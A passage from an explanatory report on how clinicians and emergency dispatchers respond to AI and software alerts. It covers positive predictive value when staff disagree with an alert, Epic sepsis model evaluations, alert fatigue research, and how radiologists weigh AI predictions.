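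The 3.4% is a rough figure, partly because its two counts come from different sets of calls. The 54 missed arrests come from the 654 arrests left after exclusions, but the 1,519 false alerts come from all 5,242 randomized calls. If dispatchers also missed 8% of the 305 excluded arrests, there would be about 25 more misses and the PPV in disagreement would be 4.9%. The 4.9% is probably too high, because help was already under way in some of the excluded cases.

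The calculation also pools the trial's two groups, but only the 32 misses in the control group show what dispatchers miss without an alert. The paper does not divide the 1,519 between the groups. Dividing them in proportion to each group's false alerts gives the control group about 766 and a PPV in disagreement of 4.0%.

The definition of disagreement is a larger source of uncertainty. The count of 1,519 leaves out calls in which the dispatcher sent a full response without suspecting an arrest. Dispatchers' PPV of 55.8% implies that they wrongly identified about 680 calls as arrests, so at least 3,600 of the 4,283 false alerts must have contradicted what the dispatcher thought was wrong with the patient. Counting all of those lowers the estimate to 1.5% or less. The plausible range is therefore about 1.5% to 5%, far below the average PPV.

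### How a more sensitive model can add nothing

How much the model's detections overlap with clinicians' can matter more than the model's sensitivity. In the following invented example, 100 patients have an emergency, and clinicians recognise 80 of them without help. Three models each give 400 false alerts, including 290 for patients whom clinicians would otherwise have left alone.

| Model | Detected cases that clinicians also recognise | Detected cases that clinicians miss | Sensitivity | PPV | PPV in disagreement |
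|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 80% | 17% | 3.3% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 90% | 18% | 3.3% |
| C | 40 | 20 | 60% | 13% | 6.5% |

Replacing model A with model B raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points and slightly raises the PPV. But clinicians were already recognising the ten extra patients that model B detects, so staff who followed every alert would recognise 90 patients with either model. Model C has the lowest sensitivity and PPV of the three, yet staff who followed its alerts would recognise all 100.

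In the Copenhagen recordings from 2014, the model detected 117 of the 253 arrests that dispatchers missed. If its misses had been unrelated to theirs, it would have detected 213, and dispatcher and model together would have found 95.6% of all arrests. They actually found 85.2%, about one percentage point more than the model alone. A developer could have calculated this overlap before the trial from the same recordings used to measure the model's sensitivity.

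### How likely must an arrest be before acting pays?

A 3.4% chance of being right may still justify acting. Let p be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, B the benefit of a needed response and C the cost of a needless one. Acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give an equivalent formula for deciding whether to treat a patient in *The threshold model revisited*, and credit it to Pauker and Kassirer. At a probability of 3.4%, acting is worthwhile if B is more than about 28 times C. At the average PPV of 17.8%, the minimum B is less than five times C. Anyone who judges the alerts by their average accuracy will therefore greatly overestimate the value of following them.

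The range of 1.5% to 5% corresponds to ratios from about 67 down to 19. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a person who accepts treatment at a 5% chance of disease, and so judges an untreated disease to be 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

The formula assumes that the clinician has to decide now, with no further information, but a dispatcher can sometimes ask another question first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two probability thresholds for this situation. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. Asking the caller a question takes a few seconds, so it can be worth doing at a probability too low to justify sending an ambulance.

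#### The case for ignoring the alert

A dispatcher who dismissed every alert that contradicted their judgement would have been right about 97% of the time. Following every alert would have added about three needless responses a day across the whole call centre, and one more recognised arrest every nine days. The extra dispatches might have delayed help for other patients, but the trial did not measure this. The delay might be negligible in a service with spare vehicles, but it could be the largest part of C in one that already has patients waiting.

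Dispatchers also know things about a call that the average figure leaves out. If the caller says the patient is now sitting up and talking, the chance of an arrest is much lower than 3.4%, even if the screen shows an alert. Ignoring the alert in such a call is good judgement. Dispatchers may also learn from experience, correctly, that alerts they disagree with are nearly always wrong.

#### The case for acting on it

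But a missed cardiac arrest is about as serious as a medical error can be. *Do differences in emergency medical services (EMS) response time to an arrest* reports that, among patients whose collapse a bystander saw, 17.5% survived at least 30 days when a bystander gave CPR, compared with 5.0% when nobody did.

Suppose that CPR caused the whole 12.5-point difference. In the trial, dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 69% of the arrests they recognised. If they had also given instructions in 69% of the 54 missed arrests, and every caller had followed them, four or five more patients would have survived, or one more survivor for about every 325 needless responses. Acting on the alerts would then do more good than harm unless a needless response did more than about 1/325 as much harm as a death.

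The real benefit of CPR is probably smaller than that. Patients who receive it differ in other ways from those who don't, and bystanders had seen the collapse in only about half of the trial's arrests. Survival is also low overall, at about 11% after 30 days in Sweden according to *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*. If the benefit is half what was assumed, one life is saved for about 650 needless responses. Most people would still accept that exchange if the ambulances were available. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from getting the right vehicles to the patient sooner.

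Needless chest compressions appear to do little harm. Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, reviewed five observational studies of 1,031 people who received compressions from a layperson and turned out not to be in cardiac arrest. Nine of them (under 1%) had an injury or complication such as a broken rib or bleeding, and another 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. The studies attributed no deaths to the compressions. Williamson and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, because records were incomplete and a broken rib may not show up until later. In 2020, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation recommended that laypeople should start CPR whenever they presume an arrest.

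Services already tolerate many needless resuscitations. In one American study in the review, 45% of the 1,700 people who received CPR under a dispatcher's instructions were not in arrest when the crew arrived. But the other 55% were, which is far above 3.4%.

For cardiac arrest, B probably exceeds 28 times C as long as enough ambulances are available, so following the alerts would have been worthwhile overall. But the dispatchers were not necessarily irrational, because they had no figure for the PPV when they disagreed with an alert, and they had to weigh a visible burden on every call against a benefit that would come about once every nine days across the whole centre. As Djulbegovic and colleagues observe, the thresholds that doctors use in practice often differ widely from the ones this kind of formula gives.

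### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis alerts have the same problem, because staff often begin treatment before the patient meets the formal criteria. The most studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use.

#### The first version

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on about 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model triggered alerts for nearly one patient in five, and a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Part of the gap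 arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but had not received antibiotics in time. They made up less than a quarter of the roughly 840 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. With 183 such patients and about 6,100 false alerts, the PPV in disagreement is about 3%, close to the Copenhagen figure. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because staff must already have been treating some of the falsely flagged patients for a suspected infection.

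The overlap had an additional cause in this case. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the patient's score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came after clinicians had recognised the problem. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign of recognition. (Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises in severe sepsis.)

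| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Even the 5% probably overstates the PPV when the clinician disagrees, because clinicians eventually placed at least one of these orders in 94% of the sepsis stays. Most of the correct early alerts were therefore for patients whom staff would have treated anyway, though perhaps later.

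In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found similar weaknesses in two county emergency departments. The model's first version detected 14.7% of sepsis cases there, with a PPV of 7.6% and a median lead time of zero minutes.

#### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, and the second performed better in all four. With thresholds set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, the first version's PPV was only 7% to 14%.

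The second version's PPV was higher, and its differences between the four systems follow from Bayes' rule.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity and the highest AUROC (0.92), but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

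High specificity can also outweigh the effect of low prevalence on PPV. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, found sepsis in 0.7% of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69. Yet the PPV was 22.9% in the younger group and 13.7% in the older one. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged only 0.8% of the younger group (a specificity of 99.2%) but about a third of the older group.

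The same study's overall PPV was 14.5% per patient but about 4% per prediction. The per-patient method uses one score from each stay, so a patient with ten false alerts counts once. For patients who develop sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and excludes any earlier false alerts. The per-prediction method checks hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

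At 14.5%, responding to an alert is worthwhile if the benefit of responding to a correct alert is about six times the burden of responding to a false one. At 4%, the benefit must be 24 times the burden. The per-patient figure (14.5%) suits an action that staff take once per stay, such as putting the patient on a watchlist. The per-prediction figure (4%) is closer to what a nurse faces when each high score triggers a new alert. Wong and colleagues found a similar gap. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who would develop it at any time during the stay.

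The PPV also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts for *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the PPV was 11.4% under the definition most common in research and 6.8% under one based on Medicare's quality rules. Fewer than half as many patients met the Medicare-based definition.

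There is better evidence that the second version detects sepsis before clinicians do than there was for the first. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under the research definition when they stopped counting predictions at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. Stopping at the first lactate test lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, although a summary measure of PPV across all thresholds rose. The second version therefore seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion.

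These results still don't give the model's PPV when clinicians disagree with it. That depends on how many patients staff would have failed to treat, which is especially hard to find here because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff eventually ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody ever recognised, the study would have counted the alert as false. The Copenhagen study could avoid this problem because a national registry recorded the arrests whether or not the dispatcher had recognised them.

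## How do frequent alerts affect the response to each one?

Clinicians judge an alert partly by the alerts they received before it. Alert fatigue can result from the number of alerts, their repetition or their frequent irrelevance. These causes lead to different predictions and need different remedies, but researchers often treat them as one problem.

### Overload, desensitization and learned distrust

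Overload means that clinicians receive more alerts than they have the time or attention to assess. If overload is why clinicians respond less, they should respond to a smaller share of alerts when many arrive together or the work is demanding, and to a larger share when the pressure eases. Their response to useful alerts should fall along with their response to useless ones, because they don't have time to tell them apart.

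Desensitization means that people respond less to a signal simply because they have encountered it many times. If desensitization occurs, clinicians should respond to a new alert often at first and less often over time, even if the alert is usually right and they have time to read it. Changing the alert's appearance should partly restore their response.

Learned distrust means that clinicians have found most of the alerts to be wrong and expect the next one to be wrong too. If this is why they ignore alerts, their response should depend on the PPV and not on the number of alerts. They would ignore a weekly warning that is nearly always false, but keep following one that appears ten times a day and is nearly always right.

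Alert overload probably does not explain the missed arrests in Copenhagen, because the software displayed only five or six alerts a day for the whole call centre. Learned distrust is a more plausible explanation, since more than four in five alerts were false. But each dispatcher saw so few alerts that it would have taken a long time to learn from experience how often they were right.

### Compliance and reliance

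Human factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. Meyer (2001) suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. A dispatcher who sends an ambulance because of an alert is complying with it. One who stops listening for signs of an arrest because no alert has appeared is relying on the software, which can lead to automation bias if the model has missed the case.

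In theory, false alarms should harm only compliance, because they are evidence about whether an alarm can be trusted but not about whether the system misses real problems. Misses should harm only reliance, because they are evidence about whether the system's silence can be trusted.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

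Students responded to correct alarms in an average of 0.41 seconds with the perfect system and 0.37 seconds with the system that missed failures. Students whose system gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no alarm took to report a failure. The students who got false alarms still acted on 93% of the correct ones, so they were probably checking the gauge first. As the theory predicts, only the false alarms harmed compliance, not the misses.

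But false alarms also harmed reliance. The students who received them tracked the target poorly even before any alarm sounded. Their system never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge when no alarm was sounding.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry with systems that made both kinds of error, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students searched blurred images for a digit after seeing a red cue (digit present) or a green one (digit absent). Students relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but showed no measurable reliance on them when 75% of red cues were right, although 90% of green cues were right in both groups. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect students' compliance with the red ones.

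Relying somewhat less on the system may not be harmful for an emergency dispatcher. The Copenhagen model missed 15% of cardiac arrests, so a dispatcher had good reason to keep listening for signs of one when there was no alert.

### Experiments with false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after too many false ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and added alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms (probability matching). For example, if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter. The other students responded to all alarms or none.

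Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If p is the share of true alarms, the chance of a correct decision is:

p² + (1 − p)²

If 25% of alarms are true and people respond to a random 25% of them, they will be right 62.5% of the time, whereas ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. In medicine, a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless response, so the best policy may be to respond to every alarm. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is then even worse. Staff who matched their response to Copenhagen's PPV of 17.8%, without being able to tell which alerts were true, would act on fewer than one in five of the true ones.

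Clinicians can usually check an alert before deciding, which makes a large difference to how they respond. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. The share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, and the researchers told participants the figures.

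In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half of the session, they responded on average to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when at least 70% were true. Individual participants used very different strategies. Among the 35 people for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 responded to some and three responded to nearly all.

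In the second experiment, participants could look up whether an alarm was true, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions after an alarm were correct. Checking took time from their other task, ordering chemicals. Groups in which at most half of the alarms were true placed an average of about 61 orders in each half of the session, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

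Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. Adding a third task had a greater effect, and participants again ignored most alarms when only 10% were true. Overload and learned distrust can therefore reinforce each other, because people with spare time check even an unreliable alarm, while busy people respond according to how reliable they expect it to be.

Copenhagen's dispatchers had no such display. They could question the caller again, but they had already asked about breathing in most of the 2014 calls where only the model detected the cardiac arrest.

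Experienced professionals may also behave differently from students. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. It found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, although 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts failed to respond more often, but there was no evidence that the additional non-responses were to true alerts, and these controllers were no slower to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. These results are encouraging, but more than half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than for most of the sepsis and cardiac arrest alerts described earlier.

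### What happens in clinics

Clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). To find out why, Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a notice that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

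Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues interpret this as overload from complex work and uninformative alerts. But the study was observational, and the researchers did not check which alerts were useful, so clinicians may instead have learned to distrust repeated alerts. Overload also does not easily explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, was responsible.

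One study found little sign that repeated alerts cause desensitization. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study cited in the paper, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

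A larger study of a single alert suggests that the total number of alerts affects physicians' responses over months, not just within one visit. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed a depression alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, through 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, but it did not interrupt the physician. Any click on its options counted as a response.

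Physicians who had seen more than 720 non-drug alerts in the previous 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding than those who had seen fewer than 125. The result was similar when the analysis controlled for stable differences between physicians. Three or more other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect, lowering the odds by 22%.

The timing is also evidence against simple desensitization. Response to the depression alert stayed at 50% to 60% through well over a year of repetition. It began to decline only after June 2019, when the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The decline was gradual, so a hospital that checks response only in the first weeks after adding new alerts could miss the drop they cause in response to existing ones.

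### Why an override rate does not show fatigue

A high override rate may mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice or correctly dismissing bad advice. Suppose two hospitals each receive 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct. If clinicians at one hospital override the 90 incorrect alerts, and clinicians at the other override 80 incorrect alerts and all 10 correct ones, both hospitals have an override rate of 90%.

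| | Correct alerts followed | Correct alerts overridden | False alerts followed | False alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Hospital B | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 90% |

Hospitals A and B have the same override rate. Staff at hospital A make no mistakes, but staff at hospital B dismiss alerts regardless of whether they are correct and miss nine of the ten patients who need help.

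Researchers can tell the two apart only by judging whether each override was appropriate, and few do. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Only one defined a measure of alert fatigue, and that measure was the number of alerts.

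Studies that judged whether overrides were appropriate had more mixed results than override rates suggest. Ray and colleagues describe one in which drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, but not the highest override rate overall. If fatigue had made doctors dismiss all alerts alike, override rates should have been similar for every type. The doctors may instead have underestimated the risk of drug interactions, perhaps because the alerts' explanations were poor.

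A small study cited by Ancker and colleagues supports overload more directly. Expert reviewers examined responses to interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, and identified the inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses below an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it would distinguish clinicians who have stopped reading alerts from those who read them and disagree.

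### AI-generated alerts

There is less evidence about fatigue from AI alerts. In April 2026, the Duke Institute of Health Innovation (DIHI) reported on a machine-learning model that predicts whether a hospital patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. An earlier warning score at Duke had not reduced deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and had caused considerable alarm fatigue among nurses. At Duke University Hospital, the new model sends 8.7 pages a day to the charge nurse of a response team. DIHI has not reported how often nurses acted on these pages or whether their response changed over time.

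Interviews show that clinicians can come to distrust alerts even when the number of alerts is tolerable. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician said of a sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another accepted false positives for more serious conditions. Some staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey of alert fatigue could therefore miss clinicians who have given up on the alerts.

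Wearable monitors, which can check vital signs continuously, raise similar problems whether or not they use AI. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies that examined alerts. The alerts' effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled alarms or avoided using them.

### Sending fewer alerts

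Reducing the number of alerts helps only if staff respond to the remaining ones often enough to make up for the cases that no longer trigger one. For the emergency department sepsis model described earlier, the higher of the two thresholds produces a fifth fewer false alerts but lowers sensitivity from 80.1% to 76.4%. If staff acted on 50% of correct alerts at the lower threshold, they would need to act on more than 52.4% at the higher one for the change to help more patients. That seems achievable, but the study did not measure whether staff would respond more often.

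#### Removing low-value alerts

The New York figures suggest that removing alerts can sometimes do little harm. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If the link between the number of reminders and acceptance is causal, removing one would make clinicians 43% more likely to accept each of the others (1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43). They would then accept almost as many reminders in total, since 2.2 × 1.43 is about 3.1. Patients would probably benefit if the removed reminder was the least useful one.

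Direct evidence of alert fatigue is weaker than it looks, because removing alerts can lower the override rate without any change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. If pharmacists overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would then override 430 of 500, or 86%, while accepting the same 70 alerts as before. To show that fatigue has eased, a study must compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the removal.

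#### Suppressing repeats

Repeated alerts are obvious candidates for suppression, as they made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings that the typical New York clinician received. When clinicians had overridden the first alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats that year for drug warnings and 87.9% for reminders. Suppressing repeats after an override would have lost about one accepted alert for every 1,000 drug warnings suppressed, but about 120 for every 1,000 reminders. A repeated reminder can still be useful because a patient who is too ill for a vaccine at one visit may be ready for it at the next.

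In an emergency, a patient's condition can change within hours, so suppressing alerts is riskier. Duke's model recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, but after one page it sends no more about that patient for six hours. The hospital lengthened this pause from four hours with help from the nurses who receive the pages. Even with the pause, the model sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay. DIHI does not report how many patients deteriorated during a pause, which we would need to know to judge its risk.

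#### Ranking alerts by urgency

Hospitals can also divide alerts into tiers so that only the most urgent ones interrupt clinicians. Duke Regional Hospital plans to label alerts critical, high or medium, with thresholds based partly on how many patients its nurses can see. The evidence for tiers is still limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found that single-site studies had shown them to be feasible, along with software that uses each prescriber's past responses to learn which alerts to suppress.

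Software that learns from past responses may also learn to hide a warning that doctors wrongly override. Ray and colleagues argue that if doctors underestimate the risk of a drug interaction, stating its severity more clearly in the alert may work better than sending fewer alerts, which could leave dangerous combinations unflagged.

A label also doesn't guarantee that staff will treat alerts differently. In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence ratings almost equally often.

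## How much weight do clinicians give to AI advice?

A clinician who reads every alert still has to decide how much to trust each one. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches how often the system is right. When calibration is poor, clinicians may reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is a form of automation bias, and so is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

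A change that makes clinicians accept more advice of every kind leads them to reject less correct advice but also to accept more wrong advice. Suppose clinicians accept 60% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, and a campaign to promote the software raises both rates by 20 percentage points. The table applies these invented rates to 100 pieces of advice from a model that is usually right and 100 from one that is usually wrong.

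| Model | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, before the campaign | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Right 80% of the time, after the campaign | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Right 20% of the time, before the campaign | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Right 20% of the time, after the campaign | 4 | 40 | 44 |

With the second model, which resembles most alerts for rare emergencies, the campaign leads clinicians to accept four more pieces of correct advice and 16 more pieces of wrong advice. That is worthwhile only if rejecting correct advice does more than four times as much harm as accepting wrong advice.

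To be well calibrated, clinicians have to know which advice to doubt. The experiments on probability matching showed that the right average level of trust is not enough.

### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much weight 227 radiologists gave to an AI's predictions. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI's predictions, so the researchers could see how the predictions changed a radiologist's assessment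 of the same X-ray.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's assessment with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

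The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a probability near zero, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgement of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two opinions. Their model uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It also uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. The best-fitting version was:

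log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

If the two opinions were independent, both weights should be 1. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect". Only 16% of the radiologists who completed the final survey thought the AI was inaccurate, so distrust of the model does not seem to be the main reason.

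Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's information. But a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer, so the harm came from a second error.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating AI advice as independent evidence when it rests on information the clinician has already used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how much independence matters. In the example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of patients without the disease.

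The odds of disease start at 1 to 999. A flag is 70 times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 70:

After the doctor's flag: (1 ÷ 999) × 70 = 0.070, a probability of 6.5%

After the AI's flag as well: 0.070 × 70 = 4.9, a probability of 83.1%

Now suppose that the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray, and that a harmless shadow that misleads one often misleads the other. Among the patients whom the doctor has flagged, the AI flags 90% of those with the disease and 50% of those without it (both figures are invented). Its flag is then only 1.8 times as likely if the disease is present:

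After both flags: 0.070 × 1.8 = 0.126, a probability of 11.2%

A doctor who ignores the overlap will think the patient very probably has the disease, when the true chance is about one in nine.

Underweighting the AI can partly offset this mistake. With the weight of 0.26 from the radiology experiment, the AI's flag would multiply the odds by 3 instead of 70, and the doctor would estimate a probability of 17%. That is fairly close to the correct 11%. If the AI's evidence were independent, however, the correct probability would be 83%, and the doctor's estimate would be much too low. A degree of scepticism that suits advice repeating what the doctor already knows can therefore be far too strong for advice that adds new information.

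Correlation neglect can also push an opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist looks at a suspicious X-ray and puts the chance at 50%. The AI predicts 30%. A radiologist who treats that prediction as independent of their own reading will raise the estimate above 50%, because 30% is higher than 10%. But if the AI usually predicts about 60% for X-rays that look this suspicious, its 30% suggests that this one is less worrying than it looks, and the radiologist should lower the estimate.

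Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by the effect that correlation neglect should have had on them.

| Predicted effect of correlation neglect | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged about 0.22 across the experiment. The gains and losses almost cancel when weighted by their shares, which is why the AI seemed to have no effect overall.

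The radiologists made this error even though their instructions stated that the AI used only the X-ray. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably does not explain the error.

The absence of an alert can mislead in the same way. In the 2014 recordings from Copenhagen, the model missed 16% of all cardiac arrests but 54% of those that dispatchers missed. A dispatcher who does not suspect an arrest and sees no alert should therefore lower their estimate of the odds of an arrest by a little under half. If they treated the absence of an alert as independent of their own judgment, they would lower it by more than four-fifths.

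### How much overlap is too much?

Amin and colleagues derived the conditions under which double counting outweighs the benefit of advice. In their model, the clinician and the AI each average a set of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. P, H and A are the precision of the background knowledge, the clinician's information and the AI's information. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher number means better information.) A clinician who treats the AI's advice as independent has an expected squared error of:

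1 ÷ (P + H + A) + 2λA ÷ (P + H + A)²

The first term is what the error would be if the two sets of clues did not overlap, and the second is the extra error from the overlap. The expected error is 1 ÷ (P + H) for the clinician alone and 1 ÷ (P + A) for the AI alone.

Comparing the first two errors gives a simple rule. If less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to the clinician, the advice always helps. If more than half are familiar, it helps only when:

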